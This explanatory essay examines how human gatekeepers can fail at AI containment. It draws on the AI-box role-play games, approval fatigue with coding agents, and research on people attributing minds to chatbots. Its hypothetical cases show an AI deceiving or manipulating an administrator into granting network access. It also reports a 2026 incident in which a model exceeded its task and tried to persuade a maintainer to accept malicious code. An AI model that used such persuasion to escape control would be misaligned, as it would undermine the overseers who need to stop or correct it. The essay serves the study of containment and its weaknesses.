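# Human susceptibility to persuasion by AI systems as a weakness of containment

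## What containment asks of people

In AI safety, containment (sometimes called boxing or confinement) means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever its aims are. A developer might run a new model on computers with no outside connection, inside a sandbox (a software environment that walls a program off from the rest of the machine), with monitoring programs that halt it if it acts outside its permitted limits. Alignment research tries to give a system aims that people would endorse, and containment is for the period when nobody can yet tell whether that has worked.

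Developers now use containment. After a series of incidents, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it would stop letting its most capable models reach the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

Besides barriers of this kind, nearly all containment plans include a gatekeeper, a person who must consent before an AI system gains access, acts or is released to the public. Human oversight is the wider term for any arrangement in which people review an AI system's outputs or actions and can stop or correct them, and some laws now require it. People see minds in chatbots, change their opinions while talking to them and rely on their advice. Any of these habits could lead a gatekeeper to approve something they should have refused, even if the technical barriers are sound. How far a containment plan can rely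 on people depends on how strong these habits are and whether gatekeepers still show them after warning and training.

### Why a contained system still has somebody to talk to

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as a person across most mental tasks. It defines containment as preventing such a system from tampering with its environment without authorisation, while keeping researchers' observations of it trustworthy. Containment therefore depends on people to give authorisation and to observe the system. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), the same three researchers agree with critics that containment is no long-term solution, and describe it as a tool for testing systems while developers work on sturdier safety properties. This testing also depends on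 people, because someone has to read the results.

A completely sealed system would influence nobody, but it would also be useless, and its makers would learn nothing about it. The practical choice is therefore how much communication to allow between the system and people outside.

Babcock and colleagues discuss a proposal to restrict the system's output to answers to a small number of multiple-choice questions. Ten questions with four options each allow 4<sup>10</sup> different sets of answers, about a million, which is 20 bits of information. A page of English prose carries a few thousand bits, on the usual rough estimate of one bit per letter. With only 20 bits, the system has little room to argue, flatter or plead, but the restriction offers much less protection against people trusting a wrong answer. If one of the questions is whether a piece of code is safe to run, and the people asking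 mean to act on the answer, a single bit is enough to cause harm.

Restricting how a system communicates with people also makes it less useful. Babcock and colleagues call a containment mechanism light if it takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium if it noticeably compromises performance or ease of development, and heavy if it severely hinders the work or the system's usefulness. Restricting a system to multiple-choice answers is heavy. In their later guidelines, they expect developers in a race to avoid heavy measures, because whoever adopted them would fall behind. That expectation has held up well for limits on conversation, since today's commercial systems are mostly meant for talking freely with people.

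### Where a person decides

In a hypothetical case, a company runs an AI system on isolated machines to look for faults in its billing software. The system reports a likely fault and requests a copy of last month's customer records, which are stored on a separate network, to confirm it.

An engineer reads the AI system's message and answers it. The system proposes a command that would copy the records, and the engineer approves or refuses. If the engineer approves, the system uses the records to write a repair, which a colleague reviews before it enters the live software. Similar requests keep arriving, so an administrator considers giving the system a standing connection to the other network. Months later, the company's managers decide whether to sell the system to other firms. One request has led to five human decisions: answering the system, approving an action, reviewing its work, granting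 it access and releasing it.

An engineer who answers the system is making a decision, though it hardly looks like one and few organisations treat it as one. The reply may give the system information it lacked, and whatever the engineer comes to believe during the exchange will affect every later step.

People who use coding agents, systems that write and run software on a user's behalf, are used to approving single actions. For a long time, Claude Code, the agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users accept 97% of these prompts and treats the figure as a sign that manual review can become a habit. But perfectly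 alert users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% deserved approval, and Anthropic supposes that most of the prompts concern safe, routine commands. The share of harmful requests that users approve would show whether they are a working safeguard.

In August 2026 Anthropic moved most of this work to an automated classifier for its individual and team subscribers. The classifier judges the agent's actions, and decisions return to the person if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement for models that work alone for hours or days. It includes controls that prompt the user for explicit approval of sensitive actions, and a monitor that can pause a whole session and alert the user, who may let the work continue after judging the alarm false. This automation leaves the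 person with fewer but harder decisions, because software handles the routine cases and the user gets the ones it has flagged while the agent was pursuing them.

People tend to keep reviewing finished work when others will bear the consequences. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer, Kai, who uses automatic mode for all of his own coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. When he has Claude Code review a colleague's proposed change under his name, he switches back to interactive mode and checks each review himself.

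More senior people make the decisions about access and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The move to internal deployment matters a good deal for containment because employees can then use the model with access to the internet and to company systems. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards for a deployment, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

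Containment relies on people who work under very different conditions. A user of a coding agent may approve dozens of actions in an afternoon, alone, while thinking about something else. A group makes release decisions a few times a year, with test results and a record of alerts in front of them. A finding about how people behave in one setting may not hold in the other.

### Separate routes to one mistaken approval

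If the billing company's system doesn't need the standing connection, and the connection would expose other machines, approving it would be a mistake. The administrator could still come to make that mistake in several ways.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, and the term does not imply wrongdoing. The system may have made an honest case for the connection that contained a flaw the administrator missed.

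Manipulation is persuasion that works by misrepresenting facts or exploiting biases rather than by giving sound reasons. The system may have kept mentioning angry customers until refusing the connection felt irresponsible, even though the customers had no bearing on whether it needed the connection.

To deceive someone is to give them a false belief through a statement or omission that conflicts with the information one has. For example, the system might report that the security team has already agreed when the messages it received show no such agreement. Deception is one means of manipulation, but a system can also manipulate people without deceiving them, as in the example of the angry customers. Philosophers dispute whether an AI system can intend to deceive as a person can, but the answer makes little difference to the gatekeeper, because the false belief leads to the same approval either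 way.

Mind attribution means treating a system as having feelings, intentions or consciousness, whether or not it has them. The administrator may have felt sorry for a system that kept getting stuck and thought it unkind to refuse again. This could happen even if the system never mentioned feelings.

Deference is adopting a system's judgement in place of one's own. For example, an administrator might approve a system's request for a connection without working through it because the last two hundred requests were all sensible. The request could be an error caused by a misread configuration file. In that case, the system had no goal of getting the connection, and none of its messages were dishonest or unfair. This kind of deference often results from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence or to miss what the automation did not flag.

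People can also act on a system's behalf, doing for it what it cannot do itself. Suppose the administrator refused at first, but the engineer, by now convinced that the system deserved a chance, argued its case over lunch until the administrator gave way. The system would have influenced the decision without ever exchanging a message with the person who had the authority to make it.

These cases all end in the same mistaken approval, but they need different remedies. A filter that caught false statements would have stopped only the story about the security team. Even a system with impeccable aims could have misread the configuration file. Similarly, an experiment on opinions cannot settle a question about deference, because someone who is very hard to argue out of an opinion may still accept a machine's recommendation without reading it.

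### The argument that the human is the weak part

Writers on AI safety worried about the gatekeeper well before chatbots were capable enough to cause concern. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a "leakproof singularity." A singularity here is a runaway process in which machines design ever more capable machines. The leakproof version would confine that process to a simulated world from which nothing could escape, so that people could study the results before deciding whether to let them out.

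Chalmers thought leakproof containment impossible, or at least pointless. People must at least observe the simulated world, and observing it already lets information out. The creators will presumably keep some way to give the systems more access, and much of the benefit they hope for depends on using it. A system that knows about its creators and can communicate with them can then describe what it would do if they let it out, such as curing diseases or ending poverty. A system far beyond human intelligence could work out which communications would succeed. Even without conversation, such a system could learn from human texts to model its observers, then behave within its own world in ways that would lead them to release it. A leakproof design would therefore have to keep information about people from getting in as well as keep the system from getting out, and Chalmers doubted that anyone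 could fully manage that.

The conclusion is strong only for systems vastly more capable than people. Chalmers was more hopeful about earlier, weaker systems, and thought that avoiding communication with them could allow a period of reasonably safe observation. Today's systems are not the superintelligence of the argument, but developers let the public converse with them, contrary to what Chalmers recommended for the early period. Developers also train them on enormous quantities of human writing, which a fully leakproof design would have kept from them. If persuasive ability keeps rising with intelligence and human resistance does not, the gatekeeper fails at some level of intelligence, but the argument does not establish which. It also assumes that persuasion has no low ceiling, which would have to be tested by measurement.

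Two years later Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the oracle AI, a more modest design that only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might well be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous. An oracle that stays within its limits can affect the world only through the people who read its answers and act on them, so all of the risk depends on what those people decide to believe.

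Babcock and colleagues propose a rough policy to address the risk that a sufficiently clever system might convince or trick an operator into letting it out. They suggest that past some level of intelligence, an untrusted system should have no two-way conversations with anyone, and that at a higher level still, people should handle even its log files and performance figures with great care. They offer little support, citing only a general reference on human vulnerability to manipulation and the role-playing games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, talked other players into releasing it. They also note that developers may connect an isolated machine to something else just to get around a technical problem, without any persuasion from an AI system.

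One defence would be to keep the system ignorant of people. Babcock and colleagues list personal details about the researchers, and books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship, among the material that could help a system get past its human guards. They consider hiding such material more practical here than in ordinary computer security, because researchers control everything the contained system learns from. But they also recognise that a system needs information about what people want in order to learn what they value, and that the same information is useful for manipulating them. In practice, developers have since not withheld this material from large language models, whose training text includes a great deal of human psychology, negotiation and salesmanship.

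### A few people, screened and trained

Babcock and colleagues observe that most research on the human side of security deals with laypeople or with staff scattered through a large company, any of whom might make a mistake. They consider the problem easier when containing an AI system under test, because only a very small number of people need to deal with it directly, and an organisation can screen them and train them carefully. But they caution that these people could face extremely clever trickery, and that nobody had yet explored countermeasures to the strategies seen in the role-playing games.

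Screening has gaps that do not depend on how clever the system is. Babcock and colleagues expect the high stakes to cause stress and mistakes. An employee might release the system out of ideological conviction. Staff may ignore or switch off an alarm that keeps going off for no apparent reason. A message might also reach someone outside the selected group who has not had the gatekeepers' training and does not understand that a harmless-looking act, such as plugging in a cable, has consequences.

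The strength of the reply depends on the decision at stake. It suits a research laboratory testing an unreleased model, or a release decision, where a company can choose committee members and give them time. It is weaker once employees in general may use a model with internet access, and it hardly applies when customers approve single actions, because nobody screens customers and few people train them. Even in the laboratory, much depends on what the training prepares people for. An engineer who has learned to distrust flattery and check every factual claim is better placed to resist manipulation, but may still approve the two-hundredth sensible-looking request of the week without examining it closely, since a long run of good requests is a reasonable ground for trust.

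## The AI-box games and what they can show

The role-playing games that Babcock and colleagues cite began as a way to settle an argument. People kept telling Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, that the safe way to build an advanced AI was to seal it in hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. Yudkowsky answered that an AI far beyond human ability would talk the programmers into releasing it, and the others said they could always refuse. In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced on a mailing list that he had tried this with two of them. He played the AI, the other person played the gatekeeper, and they talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours. Both gatekeepers let him out.

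### The rules

Yudkowsky wrote the rules down after those two games, and reports that he had followed the AI player's rules in both. The gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI. They must do so knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the words does not count. The AI player may lie, but may not use real-world inducements, such as paying or threatening the other player.

The gatekeeper may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may drop out of character to do so. The rules forbid the gatekeeper from walking away from the screen or stalling with demands that nobody could meet in a role-play. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to provide one, and both treat it as real. Afterwards the players reveal only the outcome, unless both agree to say more. Yudkowsky did not want to give people a particular argument to pick apart,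 since they would only say that they would have handled it differently.

He wanted to find out only whether a person who has firmly resolved to refuse can be certain of refusing. He did not intend the contest to be fair, and he accepts that one side might have no chance.

### The record

Yudkowsky promised the first gatekeeper, Nathan Russell, $10 for holding out, and the second, David McFadzean, $20. The game with McFadzean took about four hours, because the AI player can continue past the minimum time for as long as the gatekeeper will listen. Later, people began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let the AI out. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, having won three of his five games.

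Both of Yudkowsky's losses came in the games with more money at stake, but that could easily be luck. The early gatekeepers gave up $10 or $20 by releasing him, while the later ones stood to lose thousands. If three wins fell at random among five games, the first two games would both be wins in three of the ten possible orderings. The gatekeepers also differed in more than their stakes, since the first two had told Yudkowsky that no AI could persuade them, and he thought the later ones were mostly curious.

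Justin Corwin later played the AI in 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. LessWrong, the discussion forum where many other later players posted their results, records that he got out in many of the games but not all, without giving a count.

A LessWrong user called Tuxedage played the AI five times from 2013 onwards and won twice. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that, after losing his first game, he won as the AI against a user called SoundLogic and won another game as the gatekeeper. So many people then asked to play him that he chose the two highest bidders. Each paid $300 to play, with a further $750 at stake if they released him. Tuxedage lost both games, which lasted two and a half hours and five hours. He later won his fifth game as the AI, against an anonymous gatekeeper.

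In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) described giving in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money involved. Datawitch had almost refused to play because losing seemed impossible and the game therefore seemed a waste of time. Gatekeepers won other games. *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes losing to a gatekeeper who found the whole thing uninteresting, and *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection* is another account by someone who lost as the AI.

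### Whether the wins were real

Almost nobody outside these games has seen what the players wrote, so readers have to take the players' word for the wins. Timwi (2011), in *About the AI-Box experiment*, objected that a win shows only that Yudkowsky can get someone to post a message announcing a release. The person playing the AI is not confined, and could put pressure on the gatekeeper that a confined system could not. Others pointed out that the rules forbid this. Timwi replied that the rule doesn't prove the players obeyed it, since nobody can read the conversation. Another user added that even a transcript could be forged, so anyone suspicious enough would have to watch a game in person.

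Most of these players moved in circles that worry about AI, and readers of Datawitch's account also wondered whether some gatekeepers had given in, or pretended to, so that people would take the danger seriously. No rule could prevent this, because the only evidence of how hard a gatekeeper tried is their own report.

Players can reduce some of this doubt without publishing their logs. Outside readers read the logs of Tuxedage's win over SoundLogic and of one of his defeats, and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. This makes it very unlikely that those games were invented, though the players could still have made an arrangement outside the chat. One of Datawitch's readers proposed having a trusted third party answer a few set questions about each log, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe. A few players have published their logs, and the Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing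 (Containment)* lists one from a game between two users called MileyCyrus and Dorikka.

Datawitch gives a different reason for keeping the secrecy rule, which is that some of the conversation was too personal to post and the game would have gone differently if the players had expected an audience. That is a fair reason, but it limits what a laboratory can learn from the result, because colleagues there could normally read a record of a gatekeeper's exchanges with a system under test.

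### What the gatekeeper stood to lose

When Yudkowsky announced his first two wins, the cryptographer Hal Finney asked what the gatekeepers had thought would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He suggested that other people question each gatekeeper in public before the game to show how firm the gatekeeper's commitment was. Yudkowsky (2002) replied that this was a very interesting point and that he would suggest it for the next game.

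I think Finney's question is the most serious one for anyone who wants to apply the games to real containment, because a gatekeeper who agrees in the game to release the AI knows that nothing has actually been released.

A gatekeeper who gives in loses a little money and some pride. Someone who believed that release might kill people would have a far stronger reason to hold out.

Real stakes would also push a gatekeeper toward release, however, since refusing would mean giving up real benefits that the system could offer. Betting on the game does not reproduce this pressure, because a bet gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even when release seems right within the story. A gatekeeper with $750 at stake may therefore be harder to persuade than a real one who has come to believe, wrongly, that release would do good.

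### A simpler job, done alone

The game is much easier than the work it imitates in that the gatekeeper knows the right answer before the conversation starts, and the answer never changes. One commenter on LessWrong planned to meet every argument with the same polite refusal and be bored for two hours. An engineer who supervises a working system can't do that, because most of its requests deserve approval and the engineer has to pick out the ones that don't. The engineer's job also goes on for months. Datawitch, worn out after four hours, imagined doing the same thing for eight hours every day.

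In another respect, the game is harder for the gatekeeper. Another commenter said that someone faced with a plausible argument from a real AI would naturally think about it overnight and ask some other smart people, but the rules leave no room for either. SoundLogic's experience suggests that this matters. When asked afterwards whether releasing Tuxedage still seemed right, SoundLogic thought it over and said no, adding that it had been less a momentary lapse than a phase that lasted quite a while. If the rules had required a night's sleep before release, Tuxedage might well have lost that game. Yudkowsky mentions versions with a committee of gatekeepers, which he had not tried.

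One of Datawitch's readers compared the game to prison, where inmates talk to guards all day and very rarely talk their way out. The comparison is useful mainly because prisons have safeguards that the game lacks, such as other guards, locked doors that one person can't always open, and possible punishment for letting somebody go. The low number of escapes is evidence for those safeguards at least as much as for the willpower of individual guards. The inmates also have only ordinary human ability.

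The games therefore most closely resemble a situation where a lone employee can grant access during a conversation, and they provide much less evidence about how a group would decide whether to release an AI.

### Why the wins do not add up to a rate

Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and the arithmetic bears him out. Even if his five gatekeepers had been a random sample of some larger group, three releases in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to about 95%, on the usual 95% confidence interval. Pooling the later games would not help much, because the players were nothing like a random sample:

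- Yudkowsky's first opponents were people who had declared themselves impossible to persuade.
- Tuxedage sold places to the highest bidders.
- Datawitch played against a housemate, who knew Datawitch well.

The people who play the part of the AI are also self-selected, and they are probably more likely than most people to think they can win.

Nobody knows how many games have gone unreported. One reader of Datawitch's account had won as gatekeeper but thought the result too predictable to write up. Another mentioned an easy win from around 2015. Tuxedage believed that AI victories were the exception, and at one point knew of no winners except Yudkowsky and himself, although Corwin had also won. Since even someone so involved in the game had an incomplete list, any win rate calculated from the public accounts is not very reliable.

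The players' forecasts are a little more informative than the tally. Before the two games with $750 at stake, one gatekeeper, Alexei, gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning, and the other gave him less than 1%. Tuxedage put his own chances at 90% and 85%. The gatekeepers were right about the outcome, but both said afterwards that they had come close to giving in. Alexei concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate whether one exists. Tuxedage wondered whether gatekeepers who had paid $300 to play were exaggerating how close the games had been. Datawitch, a gatekeeper in another game, had been just as confident as these two but lost.

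Some people remain confident that they could hold out as gatekeeper. One of Datawitch's readers offered to play at odds of ten to one, staking up to $100,000 against $10,000. An AI player with more than a one in eleven chance of winning would profit on average from that bet. The offer is good evidence that the reader was sincere, but weaker evidence that the reader would have held out, since other gatekeepers were sincere too.

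Anecdotes can still settle Yudkowsky's original question of whether a person who has resolved to refuse will certainly do so, because one honest counterexample is enough to show otherwise. Dismissing all of the wins would mean supposing that several unconnected pairs of players lied, cheated or did not really try, including a pair whose log an outsider checked. That is possible, but it seems less likely than that a few people misjudged their own ability to refuse. Developers should therefore not treat a gatekeeper's own assurance as proof that the gatekeeper will refuse.

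### A human in the AI's part

All of these persuaders were human, with only a few hours and no special powers. If a person can sometimes get a determined gatekeeper to give in, a more persuasive system should manage it at least as often under the same conditions. The games the persuaders lost don't show that a gatekeeper could resist such a system, because someone who holds out against Tuxedage may still give in to a better persuader. In 2002 such systems were hypothetical, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems now beat expert human persuaders in written conversation.

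The obvious next step would be to give the AI's part to a real language model and recruit enough gatekeepers to measure how often they let it out. Nobody appears to have published such a game, and the closest case was unplanned. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in the summer of 2026 a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went outside the limits of its task and tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A maintainer's job includes deciding what goes into a project's software, so this person was a gatekeeper, but had not agreed to take part in a game.

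## Seeing a mind in a chatbot

Everyone who played gatekeeper in the AI-box games knew that a person was typing the AI's lines. Users of a real chatbot know that they are talking to software, yet many respond as though it had a mind. The usual worry about containment is that gatekeepers who do this will find the system's requests harder to refuse. Some recent experiments point to a different problem, that people resist software less because they think it has no mind that they could change.

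### ELIZA and its users

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described one of the first chatbots, ELIZA, in 1966. The program searched each typed sentence for keywords, and each keyword had rules for cutting the sentence into pieces and rebuilding them as a reply. A user who typed that they were unhappy might be asked about being unhappy. If ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase inviting the user to go on, or returned to an earlier topic. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose that role because the program had no knowledge of the world, and a therapist can ask about almost anything without seeming ignorant.

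Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and must have known what it was, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he proposed recording everyone's conversations with ELIZA, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts.

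The secretary's request is weaker evidence that she saw a mind in the program than its fame suggests. People writing in a diary also want privacy, and they don't think the diary has a mind. But she had evidently begun to type something personal, even though she knew how the program worked.

### Where the habit comes from

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, who studied communication at Stanford University, repeated experiments on how people treat one another, with a computer in place of one of the people. In one, participants took a lesson from a computer and then rated its teaching. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer rated it more favorably than those who used a different computer or paper, much as people soften criticism they deliver in person. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied that they would ever be polite to a machine. In a later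 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Nass, people did more work for a computer that had just helped them than for a different one.

Nass and his colleagues concluded that people apply social rules automatically, whatever they believe about the machine. If so, a gatekeeper who regards a system as software could still feel rude refusing its tenth request in a row, or feel that it had earned a favour. But the effect may fade as a technology becomes familiar. In a study published in 2023, Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment on desktop computers and found no sign of the effect.

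In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of why people see human qualities in some things and not others, and why some people do it more than others.

One reason people see a mind in a chatbot is that knowledge of human minds comes to mind most easily. People know human minds from the inside and have nothing comparable for other things, so they use the human case as a model for whatever resembles it. In a text window, people can observe only language, and a chatbot's language resembles a person's. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a language model seems more conscious if its replies admit possible error, have an emotional tone or refer to a personal past. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which emotional expression and comments on the model's own thinking counted for more than apparent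 knowledge, although the same cue could raise one respondent's rating and lower another's. Developers can't simply remove all of these cues, because an admission of possible error also makes a reply more useful to the person checking it.

The need to predict also leads people to see minds in things, because treating something as having beliefs and goals is a quick way to guess what it will do next. In experiments that Waytz and colleagues published in 2010, people saw more mind in a device if it seemed unpredictable or if they had a stronger incentive to understand it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that anyone can predict much of ChatGPT's output by picturing a helpful assistant with the matching beliefs and intentions.

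The last factor is the need for company, which leads lonely people to see more humanity in pets and gadgets.

An organisation can reduce loneliness among gatekeepers by choosing them carefully and not leaving one person with a system for weeks. It can do much less about their need to predict, because their job is to work out what an unfamiliar and sometimes surprising system will do. Reminding people that the system is artificial may not help much either. *The Embodied Hijack* cites research in which people kept perceiving a mind even after the researchers told them the system was artificial.

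### How common it is

The cues that lead people to think an AI system is conscious may have nothing to do with whether it is. Most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious, while others call the evidence inconclusive, according to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026). Containment does not have to wait for experts to agree. If a confined system did have experiences, people might owe it decent treatment, but granting its request for network access could still be dangerous.

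In 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100. Only 33% ruled it out by choosing 1. People who used such tools more often gave higher ratings, as Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports. Heyselaar's result for desktop computers would suggest the opposite, though people who already see a mind in a chatbot may use it more for that reason.

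In the University of Waterloo's summary, *Is AI Conscious?*, Colombatto says that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality". This overstates the result, because the two thirds includes everyone who answered 2 or more. A later experiment with a similar question better shows how strong these beliefs are. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 57% of 410 US adults chose a number above 1, but the median answer was only 6. On average, participants rated ChatGPT at 59 for mental abilities such as planning and memory, and at 12 for feelings such as fear and enjoyment. Most people therefore did not rule out consciousness, but few thought it likely.

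The mean rating for consciousness was 21.5, far above the median, because a minority gave very high ratings. That minority matters more for containment than the average rating, since one person with the right access may be enough to breach it.

It is less clear whether belief is growing. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a growing public readiness to see current technology as conscious. But 43% of Americans chose 1 in the second of these studies, compared with 33% thirteen months earlier. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public. The median member of the public put the chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed by 2024 at 5%, and the median researcher put it at 1%. For 2034, the medians were 30% for the public and 25% for researchers.

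*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts what share of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one was created, if that ever happens. The median answer was 60%. The experts' reasons included friendly, expressive design and the attachments people form to AI systems.

### Four weeks with a friendly model

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether a chatbot's manner causes people to see a mind in it, which a survey cannot establish, by changing only the model's manner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a language model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. By varying the vector's strength, they made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.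 The warmest joked, expressed emotion, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user. The coldest was formal and avoided any relationship.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the versions. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional matters or about UK policy. The researchers also randomized whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

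Kirk and colleagues report the effects below in percentage points. Each is the difference in average answers, on a 0–100 scale, between the group with the relationship-seeking versions and the group with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| What participants rated | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |
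| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
| Reliance on it, including acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend and less as a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

Over the month, participants came to like the warmer models less but grew more attached to them. In the first session the warmer models were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4, because people tired of the warm models and got used to the cold ones. Sadness at the end of conversations increased for everyone, and faster with the warmer models, though most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers classed 23% of participants as wanting the model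 more while liking it less. A month of conversations with warm models had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health.

So as not to rely only on self-reports, the researchers let participants choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% did. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high in the month-long group, which would put the rate after one conversation near 28%. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so the comparison is only suggestive. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm models but also fairly common with the coldest one, where 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt worse afterwards. Some people may have hoped for a kinder ending than they got.

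Attachment peaked when warmth was set to half its maximum strength, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model scored a little over a quarter of the maximum, and the trend was upward, so ordinary commercial models are approaching the level that had the largest effect in this experiment.

Participants' belief that AI is conscious shifted after a month of conversations, but not after a single one. An engineer who works with a system every day has far more exposure than the participants' five to ten minutes a day for four weeks, unlike a gatekeeper who sees the system once. But engineers mostly talk about work, and participants who discussed policy scored nearly 9 points lower on reliance than those who discussed their feelings. Participants also never had to decide anything on the model's behalf, and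 the effect on reliance, the measure closest to obeying a system, was among the smallest.

People found the cold models just as helpful, which may be the most useful result in the table for a laboratory. The laboratory could probably give its staff a formal version of a system under test without losing much.

### Whether seeing a mind leads to compliance

Colombatto and colleagues tested this directly. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time, no better than the participants' own first answers. When the advice differed from their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

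People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious did not take its advice more often. The correlation was slightly negative, and the data were about fifty times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. People who credited ChatGPT with more feeling took its advice a little less, while those who credited it with more intelligence took it much more. People who rated its consciousness higher nevertheless said that they trusted its advice more in general.

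This result is strong evidence against the idea that seeing a conscious being in a chatbot makes people take its word. It is a correlation, though, so something else about these people could be hiding an effect. It is also weak evidence about sympathy, because a question about the population of Colombia gives people no reason to feel sorry for ChatGPT. A test of sympathy needs a system that wants something, or appears to, as in experiments with robots that object to being switched off.

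One effect of attributing a mind to an AI, according to *AI and Consciousness*, is a tendency to shift responsibility for moral wrongs onto it. A gatekeeper who came to feel that the consequences would be the system's fault could approve its request even without liking or pitying it.

### Arguing less with a machine

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. Tomaino and his co-author told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In both cases a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's view. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what people believed about their partner.

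Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Their messages contained fewer open disagreements, negations, words such as "but" and "however", and reasons for their own position. Tomaino's explanation for the link is that each rebuttal makes people find another reason for their view, which strengthens it. Only listening doesn't strengthen their view in this way.

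In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many said that an AI could not really hold an opinion, or that its programming fixed its position. If people enjoy arguing partly because they hope to change someone's mind, they have little reason to argue with a program they see this way.

Three further tests support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they asked participants to try to persuade it. The advantage disappeared when participants in both groups got a single message that they could not answer.

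Stanford University (2025) describes experiments in which Lu, Tormala and colleagues gave all participants the same written argument against their views. People were more open to it if they thought an AI had written it, because they saw AI as better informed and more objective. This only partly agrees with Tomaino, who found that AI had no advantage in one-way messages like these. The two results could both be true if people are more willing to listen to an AI's argument without necessarily being more convinced by it.

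*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved became more critical of the arguments. But that study used formal debates, which give people a reason to argue back whoever the opponent is. In another debate experiment, reported by FBK Magazine, people who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. The researchers could not tell whether the belief or the change of mind came first, since someone who has just lost an argument may prefer to think that a machine won it. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even among participants who took the AI for a human.

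Tomaino's result is better evidence of causation than the second debate result, because the researchers randomly assigned what each person would believe. It may hold mainly for questions of taste, where few facts can decide the answer and people rely mostly on their own reasons. A request for access is partly factual and far more serious than a question about exercise times. Still, many engineers probably share the participants' starting assumption that a chatbot's position is fixed. That assumption is often wrong, since today's chatbots tend to agree with users who push back.

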